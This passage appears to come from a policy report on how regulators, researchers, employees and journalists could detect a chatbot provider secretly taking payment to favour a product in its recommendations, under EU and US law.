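| EU rules on paid ranking | Yes, if somebody paid | Consumer authorities, consumer groups, competitors | A complaint, a test purchase or a tip |
| EU digital content directive | Probably, if the harm is more than minor | Customers and consumer groups | Somebody finding out about the change |
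| EU AI Act | No | AI Office, if significant harm is likely | A complaint or the Office's own suspicion |
| EU Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT from January 2027 | Any paid promotion that counts as an ad should appear in a public archive | European Commission | An audit, research or a complaint |
| US law on deceptive practices | In effect, if silence would mislead them | FTC; state attorneys general under similar state laws | A complaint, press reports or a general study |
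| California's frontier law | No | State attorney general, on catastrophic risk only | Nothing in this case |

The contract is a legal risk for the provider on both sides of the Atlantic, but nearly everything in the last column requires someone to suspect a problem first. The Commission's experience with Grok is typical. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform. Anyone could see those images, whereas a shift of 11 percentage points in vacuum cleaner advice would not have drawn such attention.

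Even a small chance of discovery can deter a company if the penalty is large. In coordinated cross-border cases, EU countries must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of a company's turnover in the countries concerned. If that turnover is €2 billion, the fine could reach €80 million. If the brand B contract is worth €10 million, the company should expect to lose money on it at that fine when the chance of discovery is more than one in eight. Real fines are often well below the maximum, which raises the break-even point, while damage to the company's reputation lowers it. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so its deterrent is weaker. These deterrents do not prevent accidents, because companies cannot weigh the penalty for a bug they don't know about.

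### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the Commission put ChatGPT in this group as a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so they do not yet apply in December 2026.

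It is not settled how much of ChatGPT the rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) will cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that people often use the chatbot without searching. The designation decision does not appear to separate search from other uses. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a system related to search, in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks. The designation comfortably covers a question about which vacuum cleaner to buy, because answering it normally involves a web search, but it might not cover advice that the model gives without searching.

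OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service every year, and also before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to consumer protection, so the assessment should cover paid influence on recommendations. An independent auditor must check the company's compliance once a year, at the company's expense. A yearly audit should catch a lasting policy more easily than a four-week contract. An auditor who looks at how the company manages risk in general may also never read the system prompt.

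ChatGPT must also have a public archive of its ads, showing who paid for each one, when it ran and the main criteria for targeting it. A dishonest provider could leave out the brand B deal, though the omission could itself be a breach. The archive would be more useful for investigating whether ordinary advertising affects answers. To compare answers across regions, researchers need the campaign's dates and locations, which they would otherwise have to get from a cooperative advertiser.

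Researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study these risks. They apply through the authority in the country where the company is established, and the company may ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets or security. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI might ask for each brand's weekly share of recommendations and the dates of changes to the ranking software. This would provide the data on earlier answers that outside testers usually lack. Other researchers have a right only to data publicly accessible on the service's interface, which may be limited when conversations are private.

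The Commission can enforce these rights, but the process is slow. In December 2025, two years after opening a case against X, it fined the company €120 million, partly for an inadequate ad archive and for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The Digital Markets Act may eventually matter more for self-preference. It bars the largest companies, which it calls "gatekeepers", from ranking their own products above competitors' on the services it covers. It doesn't list generative AI among those services, but it does list search engines, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT is no longer far-fetched.

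### Employees, complaints and donated conversations

An employee who has seen the brand B contract can establish in one email what 20,000 test questions could not, including why the provider made the change. EU law protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of consumer law and, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter still thought legal gaps remained, and recommended a dedicated channel for reports about AI that would allow anonymous communication. The AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025.

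California's frontier law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law. Someone reporting a hidden sponsorship deal would instead rely on the state's general labour code, which protects employees who tell the authorities about suspected lawbreaking. These protections only help if someone knows that something is wrong. The salespeople, lawyers and engineers involved in a deal could report it, but a fault in the ranking software may go unnoticed.

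Customers can easily complain, but they are often mistaken, as the many reports of declining quality in unchanged models show. The maker of brand A is better placed to complain because it has money at stake, knows the market and can afford to collect a few hundred answers a month. EU consumer law lets competitors with a legitimate interest take action themselves or go to an authority. Consumer groups can also sue on behalf of many customers. Once they have presented the evidence reasonably available to them, they can ask the court to order the company to disclose more. A statistical test may therefore be enough to obtain the documents that would prove favouritism, even if the test itself falls well short of proving it.

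Users' old conversations could provide that first evidence. EU data protection law gives people a right to copies of their personal data, so they can request their chat histories and donate them to researchers. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 asks which vacuum cleaner to buy, and each donor gives 1,000 conversations, half from before the contract. Collecting 300 relevant answers from each period would take about 1,200 donors. That is feasible, since more than 37,000 people volunteered data for a Mozilla study of YouTube's recommendations in 2021. But donors are not typical users, they word their questions differently, and their chats may contain medical or financial details that researchers must remove.

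Companies can obstruct this kind of work. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political ads they saw. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the FTC, but an FTC official said the settlement did not prevent research in the public interest. The same could happen to chatbot auditors, since most of the developers Abraham and Bucknall studied restrict benchmarking in their terms. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Such a promise would help, but a company could withdraw it. The DSA gives vetted researchers a firmer right of access, but only to data about services large enough to fall under it.

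### What journalists can learn from published documents

Journalists and independent experts can be much quicker than regulators, as Anthropic's one-day reversal over Fable 5 showed, but they depend on what companies publish.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average developer scored 40 out of 100 for transparency, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall is due to changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers raised the bar for several of the 100 indicators, and four of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, were new. The scores therefore don't show that a typical company disclosed a third less than before, but they do show large gaps in what companies publish. The use of models after release, and its effects, were among the areas where companies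 disclosed least, and journalists would need that information to find out whether a chatbot treats its users well.

A published promise is still useful to outsiders. If a provider says in January that payments never affect its recommendations and quietly deletes that sentence in June, a reporter can ask why.

### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Companies object that audits, reports and inspections are expensive and favour large firms that can afford compliance departments. The EU aims its heaviest duties at large providers, since the DSA's extra rules depend on a service's number of users and the AI Act's depend mainly on how much computation was used to train the model. The computation threshold is the more doubtful of the two. The chairs who drafted the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates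 that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to update it. For a paid ranking, however, the main duty costs very little, because a provider can comply by labelling the product "Sponsored".

Secrecy is a stronger objection to inspections than to labels, because an outside expert who sees a model's weights or ranking code could leak them or later work for a competitor. The European Commission's regulation on evaluations sets security requirements and requires a check of the expert's commercial ties over at least the previous 12 months. A company under investigation may see other companies' confidential documents only through named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share them with their client. These rules reduce the risk but can't remove it, and regulators could reduce it further by asking for less. To check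 the brand B contract, they would need the system prompt, the ranking rules and some correspondence, but not the weights. For routine checks that nothing has changed, attestation or a published hash would disclose even less.

The most serious objection is that regulators lack the people to use their powers. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) writes that the unit overseeing the most advanced models is small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators even smaller. He cites a recommendation to give the AI Office at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The code's chairs had earlier called for 100 in the safety unit alone. They also wanted faster hiring and better pay, of the kind that has let the UK's AI Security Institute recruit from the leading laboratories. The Digital Omnibus now requires adequate resources for the AI Office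 but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. It also gives the Office many more systems to supervise.

The law lets the AI Office hire outside experts and recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. Officials can also order a company to explain its own system and fine it for misleading answers, but they need enough expertise to recognise that an answer is misleading. This is hardest when the cause of a harmful change lies in the model's weights. Investigating a hidden commercial deal takes less of this expertise. Consumer and competition authorities have spent decades reading contracts, comparing emails and interviewing sales staff, and those skills would be just as useful if the product were a chatbot.
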